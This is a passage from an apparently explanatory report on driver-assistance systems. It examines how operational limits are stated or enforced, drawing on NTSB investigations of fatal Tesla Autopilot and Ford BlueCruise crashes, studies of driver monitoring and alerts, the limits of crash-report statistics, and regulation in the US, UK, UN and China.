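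Drivers' feelings matter here because a Level 2 driver is legally responsible throughout. With outright switching, investigators can at least establish who was steering at a given moment. Under shared control, if the driver steers left around a lorry while the machine steers right around it, and the car hits the lorry, the driver may have to answer for a collision that they correctly tried to avoid.

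### Taking the supervisor out altogether

The opposite view is that the person should have no supervisory role while the car is inside its ODD. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers avoided a sudden obstacle better as the system's authority increased, and best when they had no control, although the drivers found high system authority less comfortable. A system that can reliably guide a driver's hands round an obstacle can presumably steer round it without the driver, and a less reliable one may pull the driver the wrong way.

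Google reached a similar conclusion from a trial with its own employees, which it described in an October 2015 report on its self-driving car project, later Waymo. In autumn 2012, it lent cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. They had to promise to pay attention all the time, and they knew that cameras were recording them. One still turned round at 65 mph to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with.

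Google concluded that people come to trust a system that needs a supervising driver very quickly once they see it working, and then find it hard to move in and out of driving. It stopped pursuing such a product and aimed for cars that could drive themselves completely.

This was a company's account of an informal trial, published three years later, and it supported the product Google was by then trying to build. It doesn't show how often the employees looked away, or whether a stricter system would have stopped them. But they had more reason than most owners to behave well, and the result agrees with the British drives in early Teslas. Banks and colleagues also recommended avoiding Level 2 after those drives.

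One reply is that removing the driver only moves the problem to the edge of the ODD and to remote staff. A robotaxi that meets thick fog or confusing roadworks still has to stop or get help, and the remote helper may know even less about the situation than a distracted driver would.

Remote staff may also have long quiet periods followed by too much work. If 500 vehicles each need help once every 50 hours, for 3 minutes at a time, there are ten requests an hour, enough to keep one assistant busy half the time. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights and 100 vehicles need help at once, the same assistant has five hours of work waiting.

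People remain involved, but they usually have more time to respond. A vehicle that has already stopped can usually wait for an answer, so a slow remote assistant causes a delay or blocks traffic, whereas a slow driver at 90 km/h may hit something. This advantage disappears if the vehicle doesn't detect that it needs help. No passenger is supposed to be watching, and a remote assistant may not be either, so the automation has to be safe enough without anyone to catch the failures it doesn't detect.

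That standard is easier to meet in a small ODD. A robotaxi company can keep its vehicles to streets it has mapped and tested, but someone driving their own car across the country will soon leave such an area. For much of that journey, the driver must still choose between driving unaided and supervising a system that may make it harder to pay attention.

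## What crash investigations show about stated and enforced limits

The maker of a Level 2 system can describe its ODD in the owner's manual and rely on drivers to keep to it, or design the system to engage only within it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, has examined fatal crashes involving both approaches. The Teslas it investigated let drivers choose which roads to use the system on, while the Fords used a map to restrict hands-free driving.

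### Three Tesla crashes

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the earliest of these crashes. On 7 May 2016, a lorry crossed US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S travelling with Autopilot on. The car hit the trailer, and the car's driver died. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined the car's data and reported that automatic emergency braking had neither warned the driver nor slowed the car. NHTSA closed its investigation without a recall.

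Highway 27A was outside Autopilot's stated domain. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves by slip roads, but vehicles could drive straight across Highway 27A. The car let the driver use Autopilot there anyway. In the European Transport Safety Council's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, is quoted blaming the death on human error combined with a lack of safeguards against using the system on certain roads.

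The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it put down to over-reliance on Autopilot. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. A light grip may not register, so he could have held the wheel for longer.

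Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, hit the side of another lorry, which was crossing its path at about 11 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The driver died. This road also allowed crossing traffic and was outside the stated domain. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for among the contributing causes.

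In both Florida crashes, the car was outside a condition limit and also met a performance limit, which was that Autopilot could not reliably respond to a lorry crossing the car's path. Crossing lorries are rare on limited-access roads, so a driver who keeps to the condition limit will seldom meet the performance limit.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling on a motorway in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into a barrier where an exit lane split off. The driver had been playing a game on his phone, and the NTSB records that he died in hospital. Tesla intended Autopilot for this type of road, so the car was inside the system's stated domain in that respect, and restricting Autopilot to motorways would not have prevented the crash.

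### How Ford enforced the limit

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with two modes. In hands-required mode, the driver must hold the wheel. In hands-free mode, the driver may let go but must watch the road. The car offers hands-free mode only in what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways that a supplier has mapped in detail and that meet Ford's requirements for lane width and curvature.

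NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the first version of BlueCruise, which ran in two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es.

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | No restriction by type | Blue Zones only |
| Top speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| How the car checks the driver | Force on the steering wheel and direction of gaze | Direction of gaze |

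Ford's hands-free and hands-required modes both need visible lane markings on each side. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode. Ford strictly enforced its road limit for hands-free driving, but drivers could use hands-required mode on most roads with suitable markings.

A camera on the steering column checked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for 5 seconds, the car displayed a message, and it also sounded a chime unless the driver was looking at the instrument cluster. If the driver ignored further alerts, the car eventually braked, either to about 6 mph or to a stop. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the 5-second timer.

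Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle it had never detected moving, even if the sensors had picked that vehicle up. Ford told investigators that at high speeds the sensors were more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that unnecessary sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind.

That reason is sensible, but Ford did not mention the 65 mph rule in the owner's manual. The manual did warn that cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes. It was also confusing about automatic emergency braking, a separate system. According to the manual, emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though it might work less well at night. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect systems of this generation to detect a stationary car reliably enough to brake for it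 at night and at highway speed.

Even a driver who had memorised the manual would not have known about the 65 mph rule. Most research on teaching drivers about limits assumes that the manufacturer has disclosed them.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The speed limit was 70 mph, the weather was clear and the road was a Blue Zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

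The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet (396 metres), which the Ford covered in 12 seconds. At that speed, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 103 metres to stop. The Ford's driver therefore had almost 9 seconds to decide to brake. The driver would have needed some of that time to recognise that the Honda was stationary, since at night a stopped car can look much like a moving one until it starts to look larger. However, another driver had reached the same Honda a few seconds earlier and changed lanes in time.

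The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He received two alerts to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The camera system's detailed record of the last 5 seconds shows that he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. The car classed him as attentive throughout and gave no further alert.

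The NTSB judged the driver's glances at the road too short to recognise the danger. It cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watching brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained a hazard. A driver on a quiet motorway at night expects stopped cars to be far rarer than that. The earlier glance calculation, which treats any look at the road as enough to notice a hazard, therefore overestimates how often a driver who looks up for less than half a second would notice one.

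The NTSB cites evidence that the Ford driver understood how BlueCruise worked and knew its limitations. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. If he did understand the system, that did not stop him from relying on it too much.

This evidence is incomplete because the driver declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed, and investigators relied partly on Ford's notes of its own conversation with him. He may have known that he had to supervise the car without knowing that its cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, since the manual did not mention it. But a driver did not need to know about that limitation to understand that he should watch the road, and he had received two reminders in the half minute before the crash.

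The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the BlueCruise driver's failure to respond to the stopped Honda because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and that his distraction stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing causes. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit, which may be why he stopped there.

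Investigators could not determine what the Ford's sensors had detected, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data from the crash. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it and the cruise control ignored it, as Ford designed it to do.

### Philadelphia

The second Ford crash happened at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and killed both men. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

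The work zone was on a Blue Zone road. Builders had moved the lanes, narrowed them from 12 feet to 11 and tightened the curve. The speed limit had dropped from 55 mph to 45, but the car's map still had the old limit. The altered lanes and curve met Ford's requirements, and Ford had not designed hands-free mode to switch off just because of roadworks. The car was therefore inside its enforced domain while travelling 27 mph over the speed limit.

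Ford offered a version of cruise control that adjusted to speed limits, using the map and road signs that the camera read. BlueCruise did not require this feature, and drivers could set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit. If the feature had been on and had read the 45 mph signs, it would have held the car to 65 mph at most. The NTSB inferred from the car's speed that the feature was off.

The speed reduced the time available to respond. The Elantra could have been in view for at least 524 feet (160 metres), assuming nothing blocked the view.

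| Speed | Time in view | Distance needed to react and stop | Time left to decide to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 5 seconds | 95 metres | 2 seconds |
| 45 mph | 7.9 seconds | 45 metres | 5.7 seconds |

The last two columns again assume a one-second reaction and hard braking. The driver may have had less time, because a car ahead of hers swerved around the Elantra at some point and could have hidden it until then.

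The recording module worked in this crash, and its data show that the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale where emergency braking required five. The rule about ignoring stationary vehicles above 65 mph probably made little difference in Philadelphia, because even a cruise control without that rule could have done almost nothing in 0.4 seconds.

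The driver was drunk, with a blood alcohol level that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Tests also found cannabis. The car's camera was designed to detect distraction and could not detect drunkenness. It recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last 5 seconds before the crash, but a still image from 2 seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The car had alerted her once to look at the road, 26 seconds before impact. Newsday, a New York newspaper, reported at the end of March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case had no trial date.

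The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to her distraction, probably by her phone. It found that the distraction stemmed from her over-reliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's failure to properly integrate its speed control with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast in a work zone.

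The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the San Antonio crash, because the driver was so drunk that she might have hit the Elantra even in a car with no automation. The NTSB inferred over-reliance from where she held the phone and from the earlier alert. It also stated that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, although it acknowledged in the same report that it had no information about how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

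### Ford's response

In a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, a Ford spokesperson said the company remained committed to safety and would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. The spokesperson also pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise."

Ford's answer may be correct, but it isn't very reassuring, because under the ISO definitions a Level 2 feature that misses an obstacle has not necessarily failed. Three people died in crashes in which the cars seem to have behaved as Ford designed them to. The answer shows that no part was broken, but not whether the design required too much of drivers.

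### What a map can and cannot prevent

The five crashes differ in which limits the cars had reached. "Inside" in the table refers to the type of road.

| Crash | Condition limit | Performance limit | Enforcement of the road limit | Driver's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Outside | Did not respond to a crossing lorry | None, manual only | Inattentive |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Inside | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | None, manual only | Playing a phone game |
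| Delray Beach, 2019 | Outside | Did not respond to a crossing lorry | None, manual only | Inattentive |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Inside | Did not respond to a stationary car | Map, for hands-free mode | Looking at the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Inside, in a work zone that met Ford's requirements | Did not respond to a stationary car until too late | Map, for hands-free mode | Drunk and probably using a phone |

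A map that confined Autopilot to limited-access roads would have kept it off at Williston and Delray Beach. The drivers would have been steering the cars themselves, which would have given them more reason to watch the road. They might still have hit the lorries that pulled out in front of them, but they would not have been waiting for Autopilot to respond.

Ford's map would not necessarily have prevented those crashes. Ford did not restrict hands-required mode by road type, so a driver could have used it on a highway with crossing traffic if the lane markings were good enough. The Teslas also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The clearest difference between the two companies' systems was therefore where drivers could let go of the wheel, and neither system reliably kept automated steering off roads like those in Florida.

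In the other three crashes, the system failed on a suitable type of road, so restricting it to motorways could not have prevented them. Restricting a system to its domain removes one cause of crashes, but drivers must still catch every failure within that domain, where the evidence on attention suggests they are least likely to be watching.

Enforcement could in principle cover some performance limits too. Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph even though, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles. If Ford had capped hands-free mode at 65 mph, the car could have enforced this part of the performance limit by checking its own speed.

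The 65 mph cap would have helped only partly, because the car would still have had to recognise a stationary vehicle, and in Philadelphia the sensors barely did so. A car held to 65 mph on a road with a 70 mph limit might also be slower than surrounding traffic. But the lower speed would have given both the sensors and the driver more time to respond, whether or not the cruise control worked.

It is harder to say whether the map made either Ford driver more complacent. A driver could assume that a road is safe for hands-free driving because the car allows it there, as some Super Cruise owners may have done. Neither Ford driver is known to have reasoned this way, and the NTSB considered the map restriction beneficial. The San Antonio driver might have looked at his navigation screen just as much in a car that allowed hands-free driving on any road.

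### What the regulator found

NHTSA closed EA22-002, its largest investigation of Autopilot, in April 2024, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. The previous December, Tesla had recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838) to update their software with more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways.

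After the update, Tesla's limit was somewhere between stated and enforced, because drivers could still use the feature on those roads but were supervised more closely there. NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation the same month it closed the first. It was concerned about crashes in cars that had the update, and about a part of the remedy that owners had to switch on and could easily switch off.

NHTSA's defects office has also examined BlueCruise, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. In such a case, investigators try to determine whether a product has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. They can establish that drivers repeatedly misuse a system, but they do not compare that system with one whose limits are enforced differently.

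### Why crash counts cannot rank the two arrangements

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers, and Ford had reported 35. These counts alone do not show that enforcing a domain with a map, as Ford does, makes a car about 70 times safer than describing the domain in a manual, as Tesla does.

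One problem is that the companies learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, and at most two of Ford's 35 reports came from those programmes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

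Without the crashes that each company learned about from transmitted data, about 415 remain for Tesla and 33 for Ford, and the ratio falls from 70 to 1 to about 13 to 1. This correction is crude, because Tesla would have heard about some of the excluded crashes anyway, but it shows how much of the gap could come from reporting.

The remaining gap says little without exposure, meaning how far people drove with each system on. The number of reported crashes is roughly

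*N* = *r* × *M* × *d*,

where *r* is the true number of crashes per mile, *M* is the number of miles driven with the system on, and *d* is the share of crashes that the company finds out about and reports. Only *N* is public for these systems. An invented example shows how badly it can mislead:

| | Stated limit | Mapped limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes, *N* | 200 | 5 |
| Share reported, *d* | 80% | 25% |
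| Actual crashes | 250 | 20 |
| Miles with the system on, *M* | 2,500 million | 100 million |
| Crashes per million miles, *r* | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The system with the stated limit has 40 times as many reports but half the crash rate. If drivers had covered 400 million miles with the mapped system and had the same number of reported crashes, its crash rate would be 0.05, lower than that of the system with the stated limit.

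Even accurate crash rates per mile would not be directly comparable, because the systems are used on different roads. Limited-access motorways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, so they have fewer crashes per mile than most other roads. A system that works only on motorways would have a lower rate than one that works everywhere, even if drivers supervised both equally well. A fair comparison would require similar roads, speeds and times of day.

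Restricting the comparison to motorways would leave out the main benefit of the map, which is keeping the system off unsuitable roads. It would also leave out the miles that people drive unaided because the system will not engage. Crashes on those miles do not appear in NHTSA's Level 2 reports. To see whether the map restriction helps overall, researchers would need to count all of the cars' crashes, with the automation on or off.

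An IIHS study compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB's summary, the cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates after adjustment for factors such as headlight quality. The IIHS concluded that partial automation was mainly a convenience.

That study compared cars from the 2013 to 2019 model years with and without partial automation, so it does not show whether mapped or stated limits work better. It does weaken one argument against strict enforcement, that blocking the system on many roads deprives drivers of protection. If partial automation does not reduce crashes, drivers lose mostly convenience when a map keeps it switched off.

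A carmaker could get a much better answer by using a software update to add a map restriction to randomly chosen cars, then comparing all crashes in cars with and without it. Both groups would have the same sensors, the same kind of owners and the same reporting, so any difference would be due to the restriction or to chance. Fatal crashes are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference, but insurance claims and sudden emergency braking are much more common.

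## Enforcing limits through software, driver monitoring and law

Ford's map kept hands-free driving to suitable roads, but it could not make either driver look up. Carmakers enforce condition limits with map restrictions and speed caps, which are fairly easy to apply because the car can measure its position and speed. They use driver monitoring to enforce the Level 2 driver's duty to watch the road. Attention is harder to measure than position, so the car infers it, usually from force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes. A lockout penalises neglect of that duty by temporarily withdrawing the feature, often for the rest of the trip.

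Performance limits mostly escape enforcement, and driver monitoring helps with them only indirectly, by keeping someone ready to brake.

### From the first warning to the lockout

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded one alert sequence in detail. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation before. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot's only measure of attention was force on the steering wheel. When the car detected no force for a while, it began the sequence below.

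| Stage | What the driver saw | What the driver heard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, written instruction, flashing blue light | Nothing | Stage 2 after up to 15 seconds |
| 2 | Icon turned red, light flashed faster | One short tone | Stage 3 after up to 10 seconds |
| 3 | Light flashed faster still | Two short tones | Stage 4 almost at once |
| 4 | Large red icon and a message that automated steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Car slowed down and locked the driver out |

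The driver could end the sequence before stage 4 by turning the wheel slightly. The car sometimes skipped a stage, but it took up to about 25 seconds to get from the first warning to the third stage. A car at 70 mph covers almost 800 metres in that time.

Ford's hands-free system instead based its warnings on the driver's eyes. According to the NTSB, a driver who ignored a silent first message got a chime 3 seconds later, then a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally the braking described earlier.

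### Fewer lockouts but more warnings

The Tesla drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alert sequences, about one every 3 miles. Their behaviour changed over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that ended at stage 1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Average length of those sequences | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Sequences that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
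| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned to stop the warnings before they escalated. But multiplying the warning rates by the average durations suggests that the time under warning rose slightly, from about 970 seconds per 1,000 miles to about 1,040. In the seconds around a stage 1 warning, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share they spent on things unrelated to driving was 9 points higher. They also let go of the wheel again sooner after a warning ended.

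In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blamed the systems themselves for training drivers to behave this way. Drivers learn to nudge the wheel if the car registers that as paying attention.

The fall in lockouts is more encouraging, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Three of the four people who experienced a lockout tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them after 2 seconds, so they may not have understood the message. With so few people and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the lockouts from ordinary practice with a new car.

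The steering sensor was also an unreliable measure of whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half of the stage 1 warnings with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences that the researchers could code.

The warnings also distracted drivers, who looked at the road 77% of the time before a stage 1 warning and 56% of the time during it, because they looked at the central screen to read the message.

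### Holding the wheel while doing something else

A second IIHS study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), shows that the position of drivers' hands can be a poor guide to their attention. It followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. One of its three groups may be the ten Volvo drivers from the 2021 trial described earlier, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

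The car monitored the wheel, and on motorways drivers in every group had both hands off it less than 1% of the time. Yet they spent between 12% and 23% of the time on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone. These figures include driving without automation, but all three groups did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist on.

Volvo updated the software twice during the study, and the second update added warnings that grew more urgent. The group that drove after this update was the most distracted of the three. The stronger warnings may not have caused this, because the researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on motorways. They had also changed the training, which was mainly about the system's ODD and limitations for the first two groups but mainly about its benefits for the last.

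### What gaze monitoring misses

A camera aimed at the driver's face avoids some of these problems. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of camera and steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone, but found serious gaps in the camera system in the two crashed cars. It compared the system with the requirements for top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme.

| | Ford's system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
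|---|---|---|
| Single look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |

In San Antonio, none of the driver's looks at the screen in the last 5 seconds before the crash exceeded 2 seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends to carmakers designing screens. The danger came from repeated looks, which Ford's system did not count. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although this includes a long look that happened mostly before those 30 seconds.

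Stricter thresholds might not have saved the other driver. With a 3-second limit, the Ford driver's second alert would have come about 10 seconds before the crash instead of 8. He would have reached the 10-second total by that alert, unless he had reset the count by looking at the road for 2 seconds in between. In that case he would probably have reached the total only in the last 3 seconds, just too late to stop.

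He had also answered two real alerts by looking up briefly and then going back to the screen, and he might have done the same with a third. The system might work better if it also counted alerts and withdrew hands-free mode after two in half a minute. Mueller and colleagues suggest a similar system that escalates faster for drivers who keep triggering alerts, but they call the idea speculative and have not tested it.

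The camera also could not tell what the driver was looking at, only roughly where their eyes pointed. In a test with a similar car, NTSB investigators found that the camera classed a driver looking at an object in front of the windscreen as watching the road. Ford had not designed it to detect drowsiness either. Even a perfect eye tracker would not have flagged the test-track drivers described earlier.

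Some engineers would rather give drivers more to do than monitor them more closely. Cooperative steering lets drivers make small corrections within the lane without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with this feature were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The figures are self-reported, and the approach can do little for systems sold as hands-free.

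### Whether strict monitoring drives people away

The main argument against strict enforcement is that it annoys drivers until they turn it off. A driver going 60 mph who got warnings as often as the Tesla group would get one roughly every three minutes, and about half of them would come when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. A driver could reasonably find this irritating.

The best evidence on how much annoyance owners tolerate comes from a system that also works during ordinary driving. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 American Subaru owners whose cars had a camera that warns of distraction and drowsiness. Of these owners, 87% usually drove with the system on, and 70% wanted it again. Only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings, most often because it gave too many alerts.

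Some of the alerts that owners considered false were probably correct. When asked what they had been doing when they received these alerts, 52% mentioned changing lanes, which is a good reason to look away, but 37% mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls.

These owners may be unusually patient. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men over 60. Subaru also helped design the questions. More importantly, its system only gives warnings, so the survey shows little about how owners would react to losing a feature for the rest of a trip. Earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite found that regular users of partial automation considered reminders mildly annoying and lockouts far worse. A penalty has to be unpleasant to be effective, which makes it hard to defend if the sensor is often wrong.

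The harm from disuse depends on what the driver switches off. A driver who turns off the monitor but keeps the automation is less safe, but a carmaker can prevent this by making the automation work only when the monitor is on, as Ford did. A driver who gives up the automation may lose little protection, given the IIHS crash comparison described earlier. A driver who turns off automatic emergency braking out of general irritation would lose much more.

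Nuisance alerts can do more harm to drivers who keep using the system than to those who stop. Drivers who get a warning every few minutes may start responding by reflex, without looking up to see what caused it.

### What the NTSB has asked for since 2017

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the six carmakers that then sold Level 2 systems to add safeguards against using the systems outside the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. It now rates five companies' responses to the second request as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

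Tesla rejected the reasoning behind the first request, telling investigators that ODD limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. This agrees with SAE's definition of Level 2, but it relies on the driver's judgement, which the NTSB had found inadequate.

The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to check that carmakers included such safeguards. In 2020 the NTSB listed NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check this among the causes of the Delray Beach crash. That year, after the Mountain View crash, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to write performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA presented some early results from its research in November 2025 but has not issued a standard. It told the NTSB that SAE had shown no interest in taking part.

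Requests for better crash data also failed. NHTSA planned to propose recording requirements for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025. In letters in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) replaced several of the old recommendations with new ones.

| Number | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can do |
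| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require cars to record Level 2 data, such as driver alerts and refusals to engage |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require monitors that count short looks away and can tell the road from an object in front of it |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding |

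None of the six recommendations explicitly repeats the 2017 request to keep systems within their design conditions, though the speed limits in H-26-1 would partly achieve this. The NTSB also did not ask Ford to restrict hands-required mode by road type. It asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot compel anyone to act on the recommendations.

### What the law restricts

Governments can regulate where a system works, what its driver does or what its seller claims. Most rules combine these.

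| Rules | Domain | Driver's behaviour | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Partly: the maker must define the system's boundaries | Yes: monitoring, warnings and lockouts | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Yes: the system must keep to its ODD | Yes: the driver must stay available | Not its main subject |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes: through authorisation | Yes: through liability | Yes |
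| US federal practice (Level 2) | No specific rule | No monitoring standard | General consumer law |
| California's Tesla case | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes, for approved Level 3 cars | Yes, in a draft Level 2 standard | Yes |

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires a supervised system to check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if they are not, and disable itself after repeated or prolonged lapses. It also forbids carmakers from misleading customers about what the system can do. The EU requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026, whether or not the automation is on.

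Regulation 157 requires the car itself to keep automated driving within the ODD. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that would cover more than motorway systems. It would rely heavily on the manufacturer's own safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

The UK Act gives the takeover request legal effect. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives but can still be prosecuted over matters such as insurance. This immunity lasts until the end of the period that a takeover request allows for resuming control. The person then has a driver's responsibilities again, even if they have not touched the wheel. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and may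 then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

This is much clearer than the position of a Level 2 driver, who shares the steering with a machine. But it is harsh on someone who misses the request, so the Act requires authorised cars to make requests perceptible and to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

The Act also creates two marketing offences. One is using terms that ministers are to reserve for authorised vehicles to market any other vehicle. The other is marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself without supervision. In 2025 the government was still consulting on the reserved terms, and it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

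In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The NTSB points out that the transport department's automated-vehicle policies cover only Levels 3 to 5. The IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rate Level 2 systems. They sometimes disagree about the same car, but both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department put a suspension of Tesla's sales licence on hold to give the company time to correct its marketing, and announced in February 2026 that Tesla had done so. The case did not change which roads Tesla's system would engage on.

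Carmakers also make claims in their advertising. At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closed her eyes and pretended to conduct an orchestra, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Florida station WDBO. The commercial suggested that drivers need not look at the road, although the name "BlueCruise" implies no particular capability.

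China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to stop exaggerating what their driver assistance could do. That September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, planned for 2027, which would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In December 2025 it approved the country's first two Level 3 models to drive themselves on named roads, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

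## Limits on automation in aviation, medicine and software agents

Pilots, doctors and programmers also supervise automation that works only within limits. How far the driving research applies to them depends on what serves as the ODD in each field, who has to step in, and how quickly.

| | Counterpart of the ODD | Who takes over | Rough time available | Closest evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
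| Aviation | Conditions for the whole system, and a more detailed set for the machine-learning part | A trained crew | Often minutes at cruising height, seconds near the ground | Flight simulations and crash investigations |
| Medicine | Intended use, plus a rule for passing on uncertain cases | A clinician | Minutes to days for most images, much less in an emergency | Tests of diagnostic advice, and a deferral experiment with wildlife photos |
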